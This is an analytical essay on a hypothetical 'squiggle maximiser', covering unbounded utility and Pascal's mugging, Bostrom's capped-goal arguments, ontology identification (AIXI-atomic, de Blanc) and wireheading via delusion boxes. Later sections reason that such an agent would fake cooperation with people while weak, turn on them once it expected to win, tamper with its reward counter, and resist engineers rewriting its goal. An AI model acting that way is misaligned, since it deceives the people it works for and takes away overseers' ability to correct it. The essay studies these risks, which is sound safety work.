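A linear utility function has no upper limit, which causes a problem that economists and mathematicians have discussed since the eighteenth century. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it comes up heads, and wins 2^n squiggles if that happens on toss n. The player has a half chance of 2 squiggles, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8 and so on. Each of these infinitely many outcomes adds 1 to the expected total, so the expected total is infinite. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) draws the usual conclusion that a rational player with linear utility should spend all available money on a ticket. A squiggle maximiser would trade its entire stock of squiggles for a ticket, even though half of all games yield only 2.

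Daniel Bernoulli's solution, in 1738, was to use the logarithm. An agent that starts with nothing and has utility log10(1 + N) would value the ticket the same as about 4 squiggles for certain, which seems more sensible. But as *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) points out, expected utility becomes infinite again if the prizes grow as the exponential of an exponential. With prizes of 10^2, 10^4, 10^8, 10^16 and so on, the logarithmic utility doubles at every toss, and each possibility again adds about 1. For any utility function without an upper limit, prizes that grow fast enough make expected utility infinite in the same way.

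The mathematician Karl Menger concluded in 1934 that utility functions must be bounded, meaning that no outcome, however good, scores above some fixed number. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) credits him with being the first to see this, and cites a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow's from 1970 that any utility function meeting the conditions of his expected utility theorem must be bounded both above and below. (Von Neumann and Morgenstern's older axioms don't require this, because they deal only with gambles that have finitely many outcomes.)

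*Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) calls Menger's conclusion incorrect and traces it to a questionable detail in Bernoulli's mathematics. The defence of the logarithm depends on the ticket price. A player whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth regards bankruptcy as infinitely bad, since the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so there is always some price they would refuse to pay. This is a reasonable point about money, but it doesn't help a squiggle maximiser. Its utility under log10(1 + N) is 0 when it has no squiggles, which is finite, so it would still stake everything on a sufficiently generous game.

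A more promising reply is that the prizes have a limit. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* argues that quantities in the real world are bounded, so their utility is finite even when the utility function has no upper limit. If there is only enough matter for 10^70 squiggles, nobody can deliver the full prize once the game passes about 232 tosses, and the ticket is worth only about 233 squiggles to a linear agent. But this reply works only if the agent is certain of the limit. If it sees even a one in a trillion chance that physics allows unlimited squiggles and that the game would deliver every prize in full, the expected total is infinite again.

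Pascal's mugging makes the same difficulty more vivid. A stranger asks a linear agent for its whole stock of 10^27 squiggles and promises 10^100 in return. The agent thinks there is only a 1 in 10^60 chance that he can deliver, but the expected return is still 10^40 squiggles, so it hands over the stock. If the agent were more sceptical, the stranger could promise 10^200 instead. Adding a digit to the exponent makes the promise vastly larger, and the agent's probability that he can deliver doesn't fall enough to offset the increase.

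Peter de Blanc turned this into a theorem in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), which considers an agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could generate, with simpler programs typically getting more. If the programs are put in a list, their probabilities shrink no faster than some computable function of their position. But the largest number that the first n programs can output grows faster than any computable function of n. So in infinitely many environments, the utility is at least one divided by the environment's probability. Each of these environments adds at least 1 to the expected-utility sum, so the expected utility of *every* policy is either infinite or undefined. De Blanc's earlier *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) reached a similar result, that a computable utility function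 has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

The 2009 theorem covers utility functions that depend on what the agent perceives, whereas a squiggle maximiser's utility depends on squiggles it may never perceive. De Blanc says his result doesn't apply to such agents, though he suspects the argument may extend to some of them. It seems likely to extend to this one if the agent gives some probability to every computable hypothesis about how many squiggles its actions would produce. A squiggle count can't be negative, so the expected-utility sum would have no negative terms to offset the positive ones. Every action would then have infinite expected utility, and the agent would have no reason to prefer making squiggles to doing nothing.

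There are several replies, and each has a price:

- **Bound the utility function.** De Blanc considers this the simplest approach, and it guarantees convergence. The agent then stops being a squiggle maximiser in the strict sense, because further squiggles eventually add almost nothing.
- **Consider fewer hypotheses.** De Blanc suggests that the agent perhaps shouldn't consider every computable environment. But somebody has to decide which possibilities to rule out completely, and no later evidence could bring them back.
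- **Ignore tiny probabilities.** The result depends on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. "Something will destroy the stock" might be likely enough to consider while each of the thousand ways it could happen falls below the threshold.
- **Penalise claims of great influence.** The economist Robin Hanson suggested that if a story involves a vast number of people, you are correspondingly unlikely to be the one person who controls what happens to all of them. This may protect an agent that cares about people. It is less clear why it would protect one that cares about squiggles, since squiggles are not observers and the agent could not have found itself in the position of one.

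Somebody could also accept the conclusion and say that a linear agent should pay the stranger. The game theorist Robert Aumann thought this kind of result unreasonable. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises his argument as follows: if utilities had no upper limit, then for any chance of winning, however small, some prize would be good enough to make the gamble preferable to a long and happy life. The paper replies that a long and happy life might have infinite utility, so that nothing is preferable to it. A person could take that view, but a squiggle maximiser has no counterpart to a long and happy life, because it would always prefer one more squiggle.

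A linear agent probably wouldn't give its stock to the first stranger who asked, because it would look for better long shots of its own. It might spend everything on searching for a way round the laws of physics. The usual story, in which the agent methodically turns planets into squiggles, depends on realistic estimates of the available matter dominating its calculations, and neither the goal nor the rule of maximising expected utility guarantees that.

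Infinite universes cause a different problem. If space goes on forever and matter everywhere is roughly like matter here, every molecule that can form by chance has already formed infinitely many times. The total number of squiggles is then infinite whatever the agent does, even if it adds another 10^48, so the agent is indifferent between all its options. Comparing the average density of squiggles doesn't help, because a finite addition doesn't change the average over an infinite space.

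The usual remedy is to count only the squiggles in the agent's future light cone, the region it could affect without anything travelling faster than light. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates that about 6 × 10^9 galaxies would be reachable even at the speed of light, so on current physics the count would be finite. The goal then refers to the agent again, but only to its location. Two squiggle maximisers in distant galaxies would therefore have slightly different goals, and each would be indifferent to squiggles that only the other could make.

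### Capping the count

An obvious remedy for the problems caused by an unbounded utility function is to cap it. Let U = min(N, 1,000,000), so the agent gains a point for each squiggle up to a million and nothing after that. The agent now values a St Petersburg ticket at about 21 squiggles. The stranger can't offer it more than a million points, so a 1 in 10^60 chance is worth practically nothing. In the earlier choice between 10^27 squiggles for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10^31, it would take the certain option, which scores a million points against an expected 1,000.

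Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that such an agent may well not stop after making its million squiggles. He considers an AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. It has finished, and all the evidence indicates that it succeeded. But a sensible agent never gives exactly zero probability to being wrong about a matter of fact. It may have miscounted, some clips may fail the test, or its memories may be false. Making more paperclips reduces the probability that it has fallen short, and nothing in its goal counts against making them, so it continues.

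Suppose the agent assigns a 1 in 10^12 chance to having no squiggles, because its senses might be faulty, and is otherwise sure that it has a million. Its expected utility is then a millionth of a point below the maximum. A person would ignore this shortfall, but the agent cares about nothing else, so it prefers a plan that recovers half of the shortfall to stopping, even if the plan uses up a planet.

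Bostrom then rejects some simple repairs. If the goal is *exactly* a million, the agent won't make extra clips, but it can keep recounting and inspecting the ones it has, and build ever more computing hardware in case it has overlooked something. If the goal refers to all the paperclips in existence, it would also have to destroy most of the world's supply. A target range, such as 999,000 to 1,001,000, fails for the same reason, because the agent can't be completely sure it is within the range. He also considers an agent that stops searching once it finds a plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success, but the first such plan it finds may not be modest. It might first think of the plan that makes success as probable as possible, and accept it because it meets the threshold.

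In the IEET commentary, Danaher admits that he doesn't know what to make of this, because Bostrom answers every proposal with a further possibility and it is hard to say how far-fetched a possibility must be before we can ignore it. His unease is understandable, but the argument requires only that some resource-intensive action would slightly raise the overall chance of success, and that the agent's utility function doesn't penalise that action. Both can be true even if the agent is probably not mistaken.

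The first of these conditions could fail. Building a vast counting machine might provoke people into attacking the agent, or cause an accident that destroys the squiggles it already has. If the added risk is greater than one in a trillion, the agent in the example would do better not to build the machine. This offers little protection, because a more capable agent would find safer ways to continue. The second condition is easier to change, by giving the agent a reason to stop.

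One way is to penalise resource use. Let U = min(N, 1,000,000) − 0.001 × E, where E is the energy the agent uses, in kilowatt-hours. If a clip takes a hundredth of a kilowatt-hour to make, the energy for a million clips subtracts only 10 points, so making them is clearly worthwhile. Afterwards, removing all remaining doubt would gain the agent at most a millionth of a point, which equals the penalty for one watt-hour. The agent would therefore use no more than one watt-hour on checking, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for six minutes.

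The difficulty is now in defining E. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* who proposed a limit on energy noted that it would "somehow" have to include all activity under the AI's control. If E covers only the electricity the agent uses itself, the agent can build a second machine with a separate supply to do the checking, but if it covers all the energy used in the world, the agent gains by cutting off everyone else's power. The penalty also has no upper limit, so Pascal's mugging returns in reverse, with the agent paralysed by remote chances of using 10^100 kilowatt-hours. Capping the penalty would prevent this, but an agent that had reached the cap could waste any amount of energy without further penalty.

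If U instead depends only on the number of squiggles that exist at a deadline, such as midnight tonight, nothing the agent does afterwards can affect it. Further counting might improve the agent's knowledge, but U doesn't depend on what the agent knows. Until midnight, however, Bostrom's argument applies in full, and a very powerful agent could do a lot of damage in a few hours. A deadline also rules out the squiggle-years formula. An agent that has to keep a million squiggles in existence for ever will always have a reason to guard them better.

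People seldom need an explicit penalty or deadline to make them stop recounting a box of paperclips, because they have other things to do. Giving the agent several goals might have a similar effect if those goals compete for its time and materials, but an agent with enough of both could achieve them all and then carry on checking.

Another commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposed a goal meant to leave no room for mischief: make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people, disturbing the world or preventing it from going on as usual. If the AI can't understand those conditions, the commenter argued, there is no reason to think it can understand "make 10 paperclips" either. But the conditions are harder to specify than the paperclips. A structural test can pick out paperclips, but nobody has a comparable test for the world going on as usual, since the world changes constantly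 and any action, including making ten paperclips, disturbs it a little.

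## Connecting the count to the agent's model of the world

The agent now has a test for squiggles and a utility function that counts them, but it can't apply either of them to the world directly. It receives data from sensors and builds a *world model*, an internal representation of what exists and of what its actions would cause. When it compares plans, it applies the test to the futures its model predicts, because those futures haven't happened and there is nothing else to examine. So something has to locate the squiggles in the model. *Ontology identification* is the problem of tying a goal to the right things in a world model whose basic categories may change. (A model's ontology is the set of categories it uses, such as atoms, waves or chairs.)

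### Finding diamonds in a model

Arbital's article on the problem uses the goal of making diamond, and describes two ways even this simple goal could go wrong. First, we might not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. We could define carbon by its protons, and protons by their quarks, but quarks may be made of something we haven't discovered. Second, we might know exactly what diamonds are, but not which part of the agent's model represents them.

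A programmer who inspects a learned model sees millions of numbers. She knows what the camera's pixel values mean because she connected the camera, but the rest are unlabelled. She might show the camera diamonds, graphite and glass, find one number that rises only for diamonds, and write a utility function that uses it. If the agent later reorganises its model to save memory, the same number could come to represent something else, such as the colour of the carpet. According to Arbital, this kind of problem is likely to arise long before any problem from new physics, because an agent would find more efficient ways to represent diamonds before it discovered anything new about their composition.

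Human goals depend on a model in the same way. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a forum post, describes this as the "pointers problem", in which human goals take their inputs from variables in people's world models and not from low-level states of the universe. For example, someone may want her sister to be happy, even though a complete list of particle positions has no entry for sisters.

### AIXI and its reward signal

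Discussions of this difficulty usually start with AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, to show that the problem isn't a shortage of computing power. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses about the world are all the computer programs that take its actions as input and predict its observations and rewards. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial probability, so a program 10 bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less likely. AIXI discards every program that has made a wrong prediction, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward according to the remaining programs, assuming it will keep choosing actions this way.

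*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody could run it. Arbital therefore often uses AIXI-tl, a finite version that considers only programs shorter than *l* bits that run in less than time *t*.

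Suppose we want AIXI-tl to maximise diamond instead of reward. The reward is easy to find, because every program outputs it in a fixed place. If a program represents diamonds at all, it does so somewhere in its working memory, in a format nobody chose. One program might predict the camera's pictures by simulating atoms, while another does equally well without representing atoms at all. Arbital gives an extreme example, in which a program simulates a whole universe where a civilisation evolves and tries to predict AIXI's inputs. To count the real diamonds, the utility function would have to decode that universe, find the civilisation, and extract from its thoughts an estimate of how many diamonds there are, which it might never have made.

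Rewarding AIXI for seeing pictures of diamonds doesn't help, because it could build a device that takes over its camera and shows it pictures of diamonds.

Wyeth and Hutter have since given AIXI a much wider class of utility functions than sums of rewards, but these are still functions of the agent's history of actions and observations. Two worlds that produce the same history get the same utility, even if one of them contains a planet of diamond that the agent hasn't observed. We could try to define the utility of a history as the number of diamonds the agent should expect, given that history. But calculating this would require a diamond count for every program, which is what we were missing in the first place.

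### AIXI-atomic

An obvious remedy is to allow only hypotheses in a format we can read. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary agent called AIXI-atomic. Its programmers live in about 1900 and know chemistry, but nobody has discovered the atomic nucleus. They let the agent consider only simulated universes of indivisible atoms. Each atom is a token with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 tokens whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 tokens, and the same few lines of code work on every hypothesis.

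Arbital then assumes away several other problems. The simulation rules reproduce everything the programmers have observed, with ad hoc patches where necessary. The agent knows how simulated light falling on its camera would become sensor data. It runs on an indestructible computer with as much power as it needs.

At first, while the evidence fits a world of indivisible atoms, the agent's type-6 tokens correspond to real carbon atoms, and the agent makes real diamonds.

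Then the agent does a new experiment, such as firing particles at gold foil, and a few of them bounce straight back. We would conclude that atoms have small, dense nuclei, but none of AIXI-atomic's hypotheses contains a nucleus. It has to explain the results with a universe of indivisible atoms. Arbital argues that the simplest such explanation is an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. This seems silly to us, but the agent has no better hypothesis.

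From then on, the agent tries to maximise diamond in the universe *outside* that imaginary computer. It treats any real diamond in front of its camera as a pattern in the simulation, so it doesn't count it. Arbital says it isn't obvious how the agent would behave. The agent might try to influence whoever built the computer, or do things that make no sense to observers.

You might think the mistake was to stop the agent from believing in nuclei. Suppose we let it consider nuclear physics too, but leave the utility function alone, so that it returns 0 for any universe without type-6 tokens. The evidence convinces the agent that nuclear physics is true, except for a one in a trillion chance that it is inside the giant atomic computer. It has two plans:

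- It can convert a moon into real diamond. This scores 0 if nuclear physics is true, because there are no type-6 tokens to count, and 0 if the agent is in the computer, because the diamond is only simulated.
- It can attempt something that would produce an expected 1,000 atoms of diamond outside the computer, if the computer exists. The expected utility is 1,000 divided by a trillion, or a billionth of a point.

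A billionth is more than 0, so the agent chooses the second plan. The one-in-a-trillion probability multiplies every plan's score, so it doesn't change their order, and a probability of one in 10^100 would lead to the same choice. The agent acts exactly as if it were certain of the improbable world. This is why Arbital treats an agent that cannot believe in nuclei as equivalent to one that gives every nuclear world the same utility. The second agent has accurate beliefs about physics, but its goal no longer refers to anything it believes in.

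Programmers today could write the utility function in terms of quantum fields. But quantum field theory is less than a century old, and the agent would fail in the same way if the fields turned out to arise from something more fundamental.

### Rebinding the goal to new physics

A diamond-making agent that learns about nuclei should conclude that the carbon atoms it was counting were always atoms with six protons in the nucleus, and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this *utility rebinding*, and nobody had a candidate formula for it when its article appeared.

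Isotopes show one reason why translating the old goal into the new model is difficult. The old model had a single kind of carbon, while the new one has three that occur in nature. About 99 per cent of carbon is carbon-12, which has six neutrons, about 1 per cent is carbon-13, and roughly one atom in a trillion is carbon-14. The old goal doesn't specify a number of neutrons because it predates their discovery, so "six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" are both reasonable translations of "type 6". A third option is to use carbon's atomic weight of about 12.01, which chemists knew before they discovered isotopes. But that figure is an average over the isotopes, and no single atom has that weight, so an agent that chose this translation would conclude that there is no carbon.

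The choice between the first two translations would hardly change what a diamond maximiser builds, but the same kind of choice can matter a lot to people. Arbital compares it to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. If we value people and then learn that minds have parts, we have to decide how much we care about a mind with only some of those parts. We could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about that. So a general formula for rebinding would settle questions of value, whether or not its designers meant it to.

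Asking its programmers may not help the agent, because its goal would then have to refer to programmers, and the old model describes them as made of indivisible atoms. If the agent can't find carbon in its new model, it may not be able to find programmers either.

A more hopeful idea is to attach the goal to a higher level of the model. A realistic agent wouldn't represent everything in atomic detail. It would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry. If its goal referred to the hard, sparkling stuff that jewellers sell, discovering nuclei might leave the goal intact, much as it did the jewellers' concept. Arbital describes this as promising, but notes that nobody had worked out how to do probability theory with multi-level models.

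A commenter under Arbital's article suspects that the diamond example creates the problem it is meant to illustrate, because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition straight into the agent's ontology, which everyone agrees would be hopeless for more complicated goals. Any serious proposal would have the agent learn from its perceptions what a word refers to, and the same method should work again after the physics changes. The commenter, who reports that Bostrom independently had the same response, still accepts that getting agents "to actually care about stuff in the real world" is a real problem.

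I would put that concession earlier, because it describes most of the problem. The objection succeeds against hand-written goals like AIXI-atomic's. But an agent that learns about diamonds from labelled pictures still has to pick out the stone as its target from among each picture's many causes, including the light that reached the camera and the pressures that formed the crystal. These difficulties make a mind with such a goal hard to specify, but they don't rule it out.

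### De Blanc's translation between models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the earliest worked-out method for translating a goal. De Blanc uses "ontological crisis" to mean that an agent has replaced its model and its utility function isn't well defined in the new one. His models have a finite number of states. For each action, a table gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and one further table gives what the agent would see in each state.

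De Blanc's method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, so it might match a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with 0.3. The new state's utility is then the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones and tests how well each model can simulate the other. If you translate a new state into the old model, apply an action there, and translate the result back, you should get something close to what the new model predicts for that action. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings. He measures the mismatches with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and picks the pair of maps with the smallest total.

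De Blanc tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program starts with random mappings between the two models and keeps making small improvements. The best result from ten runs matches the ends to the ends, the second and fourth squares to the old second and third, and the middle square to each of those two with a probability of about one half. The right end gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect.

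This is an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. If the goal had been the old second square, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the middle one. The agent would still go to a sensible place, but its original goal didn't specify a value for the middle square. The method would presumably match all three carbon isotopes to the old type 6, since they form the same bonds and the old model described only chemistry.

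De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. It also isn't tractable for large models. A model with just 300 yes-or-no features has 2^300 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and each table would need a row and a column for every state. The method works with states of the whole world and doesn't represent individual objects, so it couldn't by itself find squiggles to count.

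### Maximising the reading of the counter

AIXI avoids ontological crises because its reward arrives through a channel that never changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reward is only a proxy for changes in the world, and the agent may learn to manipulate the proxy. For example, suppose an agent's utility equals the reading on a machine that counts squiggles. If the machine stores its total in 64 bits, the highest reading is about 1.8 × 10^19. The agent could write that number into the machine's memory without making any squiggles.

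In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this possibility using a *delusion box*, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent sends the box a program that can replace the observation coming from the world with any other.

An agent that maximises reward will use the box once it is sufficiently confident that the box exists. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let P be the agent's probability that there is a box, and *r* the average reward it could earn honestly in a world that has one. If it uses the box, it can expect at least P, because the box pays the maximum reward. If it doesn't, it can expect at most P*r* + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would pay 1 every time. Using the box is therefore better when P is greater than 1/(2 − *r*). An agent that could honestly earn 0.5 would switch at a probability of two thirds, and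 one that could earn 0.9 would switch at about 91 per cent. The agent can become as confident as it needs to be by exploring.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. If an agent's goal is defined by what it observes, it will fake the observations whenever that is quicker than bringing them about. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly will feed itself something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge mostly leaves the box alone, since it can't learn about the world from data it wrote itself. (They present these results as arguments and not as full proofs.)

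An agent that has rigged its own reward may still be harmful. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can alter the agent's code, and argue that under certain conditions the best reward maximiser with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. Even with the squiggle counter at its highest reading, the agent would still have a reason to stop anyone from resetting the counter.

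Bill Hibbard proposed a solution soon afterwards in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent first infers a model of its environment from its whole history of actions and observations, then calculates utility from the states of that model. Because it usually can't be sure what state the world is in, it uses the expected utility.

His main example is a world with three hidden switches. The agent can see two of them, and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite what it sees. Left alone, the two visible switches run through a cycle of seven steps. Two switches have only four combinations, too few to track a position in a seven-step cycle, so the agent infers that there must be a third. The pattern has a 1 per cent chance of jumping at each step. If the agent overwrote its view, it would miss these jumps. The chance that none has happened falls to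 about 37 per cent after 100 steps, so its guesses would get steadily worse. The agent can predict this from its model, so it leaves its sensors alone.

An agent with a model-based utility function evaluates each plan using its current model of the world. The model predicts that rewriting the squiggle counter's memory would raise the reading but not the number of squiggles. That plan therefore scores nothing, even though the agent would see a higher reading afterwards.

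Hibbard's solution removes the incentive to fake observations, but only if the utility function picks out the right things in the model. His agent looks for "the environment variable that is not observed", and he acknowledges that this description might match nothing or several things. For realistic agents, he assumes that some algorithm does the matching. He also shows his result only by example, not for a broad class of agents. If the world is fully predictable, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from continuing to observe it.

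*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that some utility functions of this type directly endorse self-delusion. For example, the squiggle counter is part of the world, so the agent's model has one variable for the counter's reading and another for the number of squiggles. If the counter has always been accurate, the two variables have always agreed, and the utility function could easily end up depending on the reading instead of the number of squiggles. The agent would then tamper with the counter after all, even with a perfectly accurate model of what it was doing.

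If the agent's model is mistaken, a utility function defined in terms of that model can be mistaken too. Hibbard's note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* mentions someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes to fix this by recomputing the model and the utility function as the agent gathers more data. The agent would then routinely rebind "squiggle" to something in its new model. An agent that expects this might try to influence the outcome, for example by arranging the evidence so that "squiggle" comes to mean something easier to make. For this reason, Arbital lists it as still to be proved that the agent would treat the boundaries of its categories as a historical fact that its actions can't change.

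### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made progress on parts of the problem, including how to work out an agent's world model from its behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep performing well when somebody interferes with their environment. Under the theorem's assumptions, such an agent's behaviour determines an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its utility, and the approximation becomes exact as the agent's performance approaches the optimum. For example, if an agent chooses between two treatments, a hidden variable determines which one works, and we know that the agent wants to cure the patient, then its choices under different conditions reveal what it believes about the hidden variable. *General agents contain world models* (2025) has a related result that recovers the real dynamics of the environment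 from the agent's policy, though under different assumptions it could recover something like the agent's own model.

These results show that a capable agent's behaviour contains a good deal of information about its model. They don't show where in its memory the agent represents diamonds, which a designer needs to know to attach a utility function. The theorem about treatments also requires that we already know the agent's utility function.

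In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) asks which parts of a utility function should change when an agent revises its beliefs about causes. If you learn that a headache pill has no effect, the value of taking it should stop depending on whether you have a headache. Vassend's condition is that once you take a variable's direct effects into account, its value shouldn't depend on anything else except possibly its causes. He proves that a utility function that meets this condition can be split into local terms, and identifies which terms need revising when the causal model changes. A squiggle maximiser that discovered its factory was producing rubbish could therefore revise the value of the factory without changing the value of squiggles. But the method starts from a given set of variables, and it doesn't show which new variable corresponds to an old one after the discovery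 of nuclei.

There is also some experimental evidence that separately learned models can be similar enough to translate. In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on different views of the same environment without letting them communicate. The agents' internal representations were related by an approximate linear isometry (roughly, a rotation that preserves distances), even when the views had few pixels in common. This result is encouraging for the problem of unknown representation, at least for models of similar design, but the experiment didn't involve one model discovering that the other's basic objects have parts.

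Two mathematical theories try to explain when such agreement should happen. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, from 2025, is about how to organise a description of the world into concepts. *Elementary condensation* summarises the theory as claiming that a body of data has a correct set of concepts, and that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on it. The central result is an objectivity theorem, and *Research directions in condensation* describes how its author would like the theory to develop. *Condensation*, a review, compares the theory's aims and methods with those of the second theory, John Wentworth's work on natural latents.

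In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables. For example, if a gas has settled to an even temperature, you can work out that temperature from either of two separate portions. Once you know the temperature, you learn nothing more about one portion by examining the other. A hidden variable with both properties is a *natural latent*.

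If Alice's variable is a natural latent, she can be sure that Bob's variables determine it, provided they fully explain the connection between the two portions. His explanation must contain whatever the portions have in common, including the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Alice has this guarantee only if her variable can be worked out from each portion by itself, because Bob could use the complete state of either portion as his hidden variable.

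This may well apply to diamond as a kind of material, because any chip of a crystal shows how its atoms are arranged, and two distant chips probably have little else in common. It doesn't apply to the number of diamonds in the world, which can't be worked out from one small region, so the agent would have to translate the kind and then count the diamonds itself. Natural latents also don't always exist, and the theorem guarantees that a translation is possible but doesn't identify which of Bob's variables to use.

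The approximate version of the theorem is a greater worry for a maximiser. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and takes the median result (in effect, whichever side came up more often). If every bias is equally likely, the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair, whose median is itself close to a coin toss, with about one bit of uncertainty. The average is small only because such coins are rare. But if a slightly wrong translation of "squiggle" had an unforeseen maximum at some rare arrangement of matter, the agent would make that arrangement common.

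## What an agent with this goal would choose to do

Once a squiggle maximiser has a test, a count and a world model, we can predict its behaviour largely by arithmetic. The examples below assume that utility is the number of squiggles at the end and that squiggles never break. The agent is risk-neutral because its utility is linear in that number.

### Expand or produce

A squiggle maximiser has one factory and ten years. Each year, a factory can either build another factory like itself or make one squiggle. If the first factory makes squiggles from the start, the agent ends up with 10. If the agent spends the first k years doubling its factories, it has 2^k of them for the remaining 10 − k years and ends up with 2^k × (10 − k) squiggles.

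| Years of expansion | Factories | Years of production | Squiggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 160 |
| 7 | 128 | 3 | 384 |
| 8 | 256 | 2 | 512 |
| 9 | 512 | 1 | 512 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |

The two best plans build only factories for the first eight or nine years, then make 512 squiggles in the time left. To see why they tie, suppose there are r years left. A factory that makes squiggles throughout produces r of them. If it builds a copy in the first year, the two factories produce 2(r − 1) in the remaining years. That is more than r when r is greater than 2, and equal to r when r is 2.

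The advantage of expanding grows quickly with the time available. Over 100 years, the best plan yields about 6 × 10^29 squiggles, compared with 100 from producing throughout. With slower growth, the agent would start producing earlier. If the number of factories can grow by only 10 per cent a year, expanding raises the total only when more than 11 years remain, so an agent with ten years would start production at once. With 100 years, it would expand for the first 89 and finish with about 53,000 squiggles.

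The risk of losing its factories also gives the agent a reason to start making squiggles sooner. Suppose the factories again double every year, but at the end of each year there is an even chance that the agent loses them all and keeps only the squiggles it has already made. Doubling then gains nothing on average, and the agent does best to make squiggles from the start. It could also put some effort into protecting the factories, since losing them would mean losing all the squiggles they were going to make.

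### Fight or share

Suppose the agent and a rival both want the same stock of material. If they fight, the agent has a 60 per cent chance of winning. The fighting destroys 30 per cent of the material, and the loser gets nothing. On average, the agent would end up with 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 per cent of the original stock. If the rival offers 45 per cent without a fight, the agent accepts. With enough material for a million squiggles, accepting guarantees 450,000, compared with an average of 420,000 from fighting.

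The rival may well want to make such an offer. If it also values the material in proportion to the amount, a fight is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 0.4 × 0.7 = 28 per cent of the material. Any agreement that gives the squiggle maximiser between 42 and 72 per cent is therefore better for both of them than a fight. The range is 30 percentage points wide because fighting would destroy 30 per cent of the material.

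A weak squiggle maximiser could gain from cooperation even if nobody threatened it. Suppose it can make 10 squiggles an hour with its own tools, or earn enough from an hour of bookkeeping to buy 50 from a manufacturer. It would take the job, and do it carefully if careless bookkeepers lose their jobs. People could employ such an agent for years without noticing anything wrong. It could work for them without any goodwill towards them, as long as it expected to get more squiggles that way than by robbing them.

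The agent would stop cooperating when that expectation changed. If its chance of winning the fight rose from 60 to 65 per cent, fighting would be worth 45.5 per cent of the material, and it would reject the offer of 45 per cent. If it became 99 per cent sure of winning a fight that destroyed only 1 per cent, it would refuse anything below about 98 per cent. Bostrom made the same point in 2012 about an agent that wants only to calculate decimals of pi. It may behave well while that produces more digits, but it would destroy people once it expected that to produce more.

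A rival that foresaw this might attack early, while it still had a good chance of winning. The agent would then want to make its promises believable, perhaps by giving up its weapons or letting the rival inspect its factories. It places no value on keeping its word, but it would spend resources on a guarantee if that prevented a destructive war.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that one agent can have power without reducing another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to go along with any topping another suggests, so that each has complete power over the order. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it. People and a squiggle maximiser are in this position, at least in the long run, because an atom used in a squiggle can't be used for anything else.

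### Keep or change the goal

Suppose engineers want to rewrite the agent so that it makes thumbtacks. The agent expects to make a million squiggles if they leave it alone and none if they rewrite it. The rewritten agent would be satisfied with its thumbtacks, but the present agent's utility function counts only squiggles. It would therefore give up any number of squiggles short of a million to prevent the change. This is the standard argument for goal preservation, and it applies to a great many other goals.

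The agent's preference for keeping its goal is only instrumental, so it would let the goal be changed if that led to enough squiggles. If the engineers could reliably promise it two million squiggles in return for letting them rewrite it, it would agree. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* describes an agent that can serve its goal only by letting it change. The agent wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button restores its original goal. If it refused to let its goal change, it could never press the left button.

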